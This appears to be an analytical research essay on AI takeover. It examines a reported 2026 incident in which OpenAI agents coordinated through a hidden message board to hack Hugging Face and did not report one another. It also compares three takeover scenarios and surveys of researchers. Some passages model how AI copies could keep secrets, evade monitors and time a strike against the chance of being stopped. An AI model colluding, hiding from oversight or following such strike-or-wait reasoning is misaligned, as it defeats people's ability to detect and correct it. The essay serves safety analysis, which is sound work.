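*OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company* (Small, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents can work together to break into well-defended commercial systems. The incident supports that conclusion and weakens any argument that a narrow attack by many AIs would need a human or a central program to organise it. However, the cooperation may not have been wholly spontaneous. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have made them more likely to follow requests on the board.

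The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had joined to get information about the scoring. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident does not show whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. The agents also had no industrial base to maintain, because OpenAI supplied the computers and electricity. Early on 12 July, many of them, including all 11 main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack dwindled.

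METR's findings need some caution because it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR says the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI also limited the investigation mostly to one week, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that OpenAI staff traced the story's origins to 7 May, before that week.

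### Could a thousand copies keep a secret?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' improvised message board on 27 June, but staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI erased the board and restarted its experiments on 7 July, but new agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

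The agents' traffic exposed them each time, and no agent reported the others. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, or that they had no means of doing it.

Human conspiracies are more exposed to informers. If each member independently has a 0.001 chance of leaking the secret, a group of 1,000 has a 37% chance of keeping it (0.999^1000). A group of 100 would have a 90% chance, and a group of 5,000 less than 1%.

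The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He estimated a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year from three exposed secrets, including the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or 125 people for a century, with a 5% risk of exposure. A thousand people would have a 96% chance of keeping one for ten years. The 37% in the simpler calculation therefore depends heavily on the assumed leak rate.

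Critics, including the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, dispute Grimes's choice of cases. All three secrets came out, and leaving out those that never did makes leaks look more common than they are. But Grimes also counted whole workforces as conspirators, when most employees knew nothing to leak, which makes each insider look more discreet than they were. The two errors bias his estimate in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger, so his model is better at showing how the number of insiders affects the risk of a leak than at predicting how long a particular secret will last.

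The assumption of independence does not hold for copies of an AI model. If they have the same weights and are in similar situations, whatever keeps one silent will probably keep the others silent too. The next table keeps the 0.001 chance of a leak and varies only how similar the members are.

| Group of 1,000 | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 37% |
| Copies of ten models, where all copies of a model act alike | 99% |
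| Copies of one model that all act alike | 99.9% |

Real copies would fall between the first row and the last, because they see different things and can reach different decisions. One agent in the July incident judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

The silence of all 1,200 agents is still informative. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, all of them would have kept quiet only about six times in a million. Either the chance was far lower than 1%, or their decisions were closely linked. But their silence may amount to little more than one observation of one model in one situation, so it should not be counted as 1,200 separate proofs that AI systems do not inform on one another.

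The agents also weren't guarding a secret as plotters would. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. A group planning a takeover would have to hide its messages as well as avoid confessing, and each extra copy adds messages and logs that a monitor might notice. If a monitor had an independent 0.001 chance of catching each of 1,000 copies, the chance that it caught none of them would be 37%. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected what the agents were doing.

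Discovery also does more damage to a group of copies than to a group of human conspirators. Police who catch one conspirator learn about that person and perhaps a few contacts, but investigators who catch one copy can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times and see what it does. The developer can then withdraw the model everywhere, as OpenAI did with its research model after the incident, restricting access so tightly that METR could not question it.

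The same similarity between copies might make reporting spread as fast as the attack did. Researchers could test this by rerunning a similar evaluation in a sealed environment and giving half of the groups a clearly marked way to report misconduct to a person. If many copies used it, this simple addition would make large conspiracies much harder to hide. If none did, adding more copies of the same model as watchdogs would offer little protection.

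## Do detailed scenarios keep the two paths apart?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to generate their own electricity or replace broken processors. No experiment has put AI systems in charge of such work, so the only complete accounts of a takeover are fictional scenarios. Three scenarios from 2025 are detailed enough to show which steps are narrow projects and which need a broad range of supplies and upkeep.

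*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using its model Agent-4 after staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Agent-4 secretly designs the next model, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. This is a narrow project, carried out by 300,000 copies inside one company's computers. Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. In 2028 the United States and China open special economic zones where AI systems direct human workers in building factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. This step is broad provision. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The attack is another narrow project.

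*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable starts with narrow projects. It solves maths problems in a way that leads its developer to train later copies to follow its plans, and those copies steal the model's weights and gain access to 2,000 processors. For about five months, copies accumulate resources by freelancing, running scams, befriending lonely people and influencing lobbyists. Sable then secretly causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. People devote every AI processor in the world to Sable-mini, a smaller version, because it can design cures. Treating the sick and replacing the dead with robots requires broad provision for more than two years. Finally, Sable learns to redesign itself and builds microscopic machines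 that make human industry unnecessary.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer imagines an AI that moves faster. The AI, called U3, hacks its developer's computers, earns money online and hides processors around the world. It hires laboratory staff through front companies and stocks secret bases on every major continent. It then forges messages that start a war between the United States and China, and releases biological weapons. The hacking, the forgery and the weapons are narrow projects, while the bases need many different supplies. Rebuilding industry afterwards is broad provision, and human recruits do much of the work until robots outnumber them in 2031. Clymer's dates are slightly inconsistent, since he puts the start of the war in July 2026 but the biological attack, which comes two weeks later, in June.

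| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | Clymer's U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated before the strike | Governments' trust, weapons, factories and robots | Money, human helpers and a model in worldwide use | Money, hidden processors, laboratories and stocked bases |
| Who supplies it | Investors, governments and human workers, then robots | Employers, fraud victims and people it has befriended or bribed | Employers, markets and staff who do not know whom they work for |
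| What the strike is for | Clearing people off land that the AI wants | Weakening human control while keeping useful workers | Destroying society before rival AIs grow stronger |
| Who keeps the machines running afterwards | Robots | Surviving people, then robots as well | Recruits and captured survivors, then robots |
| Time from first gains to the strike | About two and a half years | At least five months | Three or four months |
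| Time the AI still needs people after the strike | None | About two and a half years | About four and a half years |

In all three stories, the AI relies on broad provision for years. Those years come before the strike in *AI 2027* and mostly after it in the other two.

### What the strikes achieve

In *AI 2027*, people lose control long before they die. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By late 2029 everyone knows the AI could overpower them, though most people are enjoying a generous basic income and do not expect it to. Under the definition used here, the AI has by then completed its takeover through resource accumulation. Buterin's argument that better defences could stop the pathogen is therefore more about whether people would survive the takeover than whether they could prevent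 it.

Agent-5 gets this far without escaping from its developer. Kokotajlo and Lifland think escape is possible but not the most likely course, because a trusted AI would risk more by escaping than it would gain. They do not give Agent-5 magical powers of persuasion, and they think the story would work even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since it gives useful advice and important people already want to believe it is safe. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it keeps working through existing institutions.

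Sable's attack, a disease, is also a way of accumulating resources. Within six months it has killed a tenth of humanity, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation, and Sable's smaller version gets all the world's AI processors because of the demand for cures. Sable would have gained none of this by killing everyone quickly. It chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save, because it still needs people to maintain the data centres.

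U3's attack comes closest to a decisive strike because it is meant to bring society down quickly. But U3 does not rely on the weapon alone to win. It first gets the two strongest armies to use up their missiles on each other, much as the AI in Christiano's 2026 scenario plays people with conflicting goals against one another. After the attack, it offers vaccines and disease-resistant crops to governments that surrender, and Russia accepts.

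### Provision without an explanation

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain more of the industrial work than the other writers do. They compare the growth of the robot economy to car factories' switch to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligent managers could make such a change about five times as fast. They also estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A factory that made factories might therefore reproduce itself within a year. However, a car plant does not make presses or robots, and the estimate leaves out the plants that supply its steel, batteries and chips. Binder's calculation includes suppliers and gives a similar pace, so the speed is less doubtful than the planning.

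In the scenario, an AI centrally plans the zones' economy. This is manageable at first, because the zones can buy equipment and ore from the human economy, which still has prices and experienced suppliers. But by 2030 the robot economy has outgrown the human one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the superintelligences to find new mines and invent new ways of processing ore, but the scenario does not describe how the metal would be allocated without prices.

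The Sable story has a gap during the pandemic. In SuperSummary's account, factories start making humanoid robots about a year and a half after the outbreak. Labour shortages explain why people would want the robots, but not how a sick population would build the factories and supply them with motors, metal and chips.

The story's last step has the least support. Sable develops its first molecular factories in about a week, and later ones may double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become nearly 17 million in a day, and human labor would no longer matter. These factories are essentially the invention in Yudkowsky's earlier strike story, and the same doubts apply, although Sable can run many tiny experiments at once.

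Clymer describes the hardest work only briefly. U3's recruits set up production of radios, vaccines and protective suits, then "industry quickly recovers", and by 2029 U3 is building nuclear power plants. Robots could not have done much of this at the start, because in August 2026 people outnumber them a million to one, so there are only about 8,000 in the world.

A reader of Clymer's story objected that the surviving 3% of humanity could not maintain all the industry the AI needs, so it would soon stop working. Three per cent is about 240 million people, more than the tens of millions that Cotra thinks AI depends on today. But many of them are starving and scattered, and few would have the right skills. TSMC has roughly 80,000 employees, so only about 2,400 would be alive if survival were random. U3 could have protected skilled workers in advance, but in the story it protects criminal groups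 and cult leaders, because they are easy to manipulate.

The processors would last longer than the reader suggests. U3 has hidden the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. If 9% failed each year, about 6,500 would still work at the start of 2031, provided U3 could keep them powered and cooled. U3 might therefore survive for years on its existing hardware, but rebuilding an industry that can make new processors would be much harder.

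The writers also assume that copies of an AI cooperate extremely well. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory bank and act as a "near-perfect hive mind". Sable starts as one mind spread over 200,000 processors, and U3's copies recognise one another by signals that people would miss. The real agents of July 2026 worked together much less smoothly.

A video version of the Sable story replaces its single mind with many separate copies. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without major breakthroughs in design. The change makes the AI more realistic, but it also means the copies would have to divide up the work and catch one another's mistakes.

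### Why one AI waits and another strikes

U3 could take a slower path and wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies and for companies to put it in charge of the economy, but rival AIs are becoming more capable every day. Sable sabotages most of its competitors and attacks when it cannot reach some isolated military laboratories. Agent-5 also has a rival, in China, but makes a deal with it, so it can wait.

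In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala expects the threshold for an AI turning against people to vary a great deal with the AI's goals and assets. An AI that rebels might only want to act more independently and defend itself against a stronger AI that wants to take over the world.

The choice between striking and waiting can be put as a simple formula. Suppose an AI would win with probability p₀ if it struck now and p₁ if it struck in a year, and that there is a chance h that people will discover or replace it in the meantime. Waiting gives it the better odds when

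(1 − h) × p₁ > p₀.

If a year of gathering resources would raise the AI's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, it should wait unless its chance of being stopped during that year is above 50%. If its chance of winning would rise only from 95% to 97%, it should strike now if the risk of being stopped is just over 2% or higher. If its rivals are gaining on it, its chance of winning may be lower after a year, in which case it should strike now whatever the risk of being stopped.

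By 2029 the joint successor in *AI 2027* has no rival, and human monitors pose little threat to it, so h is close to zero and even a small gain in reliability is worth waiting for. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that a delay of a few years would reduce the resources such an AI could eventually reach in space by only a tiny fraction. An AI that cared mainly about the next few years would have less reason to wait.

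The formula assumes that the AI gets nothing unless it wins. If working for people already gave it 70% of what victory would, it should not risk a strike with a 60% chance of success. This is one way an AI's assets could make it more cautious.

Better monitoring raises h, so it could provoke an earlier attack that is less likely to succeed. People would usually be safer facing a weaker attack than one the AI had prepared for years. But Sotala warns that an AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people even if it never took control.

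### Can stories count as evidence?

Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a takeover story that contains dozens of events.

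Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that *AI 2027* depicts only one of many possible futures. They argue that writing a concrete scenario forced them to notice questions that vaguer accounts miss, and lets others judge later who was right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They warn that their forecasts up to 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones. A correct forecast about data centres in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that robots could build factories at the speed they describe for 2028.

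Clymer calls his story a nightmare he finds plausible, not a prediction, and says his guesses are probably "wildly off". He asks readers who think governments would simply stop U3 to remember that the AI would be much cleverer than he is. That is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but the same argument could excuse any missing step in the story. Clymer sees this problem, and says he wrote the ending because appealing to a "superintelligence of the gaps" did not satisfy him.

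Yudkowsky and Soares defend only the outcome of their scenario and, according to SuperSummary, treat the details as illustrations. They compare the contest to a game against the chess program Stockfish, whose moves nobody can predict but whose victory is easy to predict. But Stockfish starts with a full set of pieces, and a grandmaster could expect to beat it if it started without its queen. An AI without robots or a power supply of its own would also start at a disadvantage, and the comparison does not show how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome. Clymer also uses chess, but says U3 is a queen ahead because by then it controls a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

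In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They think Sable could have gone directly from its first night of thinking to superintelligence, but that readers would have found this less plausible. Sable's long dependence on people is therefore partly a storytelling choice and only weak evidence that a real AI would need them for so long.

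*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* also argues that blocking one route would not help in the long run. If people secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order, a superintelligence could start a cult or buy robots to build a secret laboratory. Those are real alternatives, but a cult needs followers and a secret laboratory needs equipment and supplies, so closing the easiest routes would still increase the coordination a takeover requires and give people more chances to notice.

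The agreement among the three stories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors know one another's work. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story, and Larsen used to do research at MIRI. A stronger test would be to have engineers who run power grids and chip factories write the years after the strike, without telling them which side should win.

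### How researchers divided their probabilities

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide their probability among five scenarios (a single superintelligence, Christiano's two failures, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse) and "other".

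The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. For example, if 30 of the 75 researchers had given a scenario 60% and the other 45 had given it 10%, the median would be 10%, although the average would be 30% and those 30 would have thought the scenario more likely than all the others together. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* saw the disagreement as another reason not to take the results of an earlier survey too seriously.

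The answers do not show how many researchers expected a decisive strike. Someone who chose the single-superintelligence scenario may have imagined an attack within days, or one that came only after several years of building factories. The respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed and before any of the three stories appeared.

Later surveys have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is rather than how it would happen. AI Impacts, for example, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the questions did not specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned.

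Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 question with a large group. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity in a new survey by asking respondents to imagine the day people can no longer take back control, and to say who would be running the power stations and chip factories on that day and a year later.
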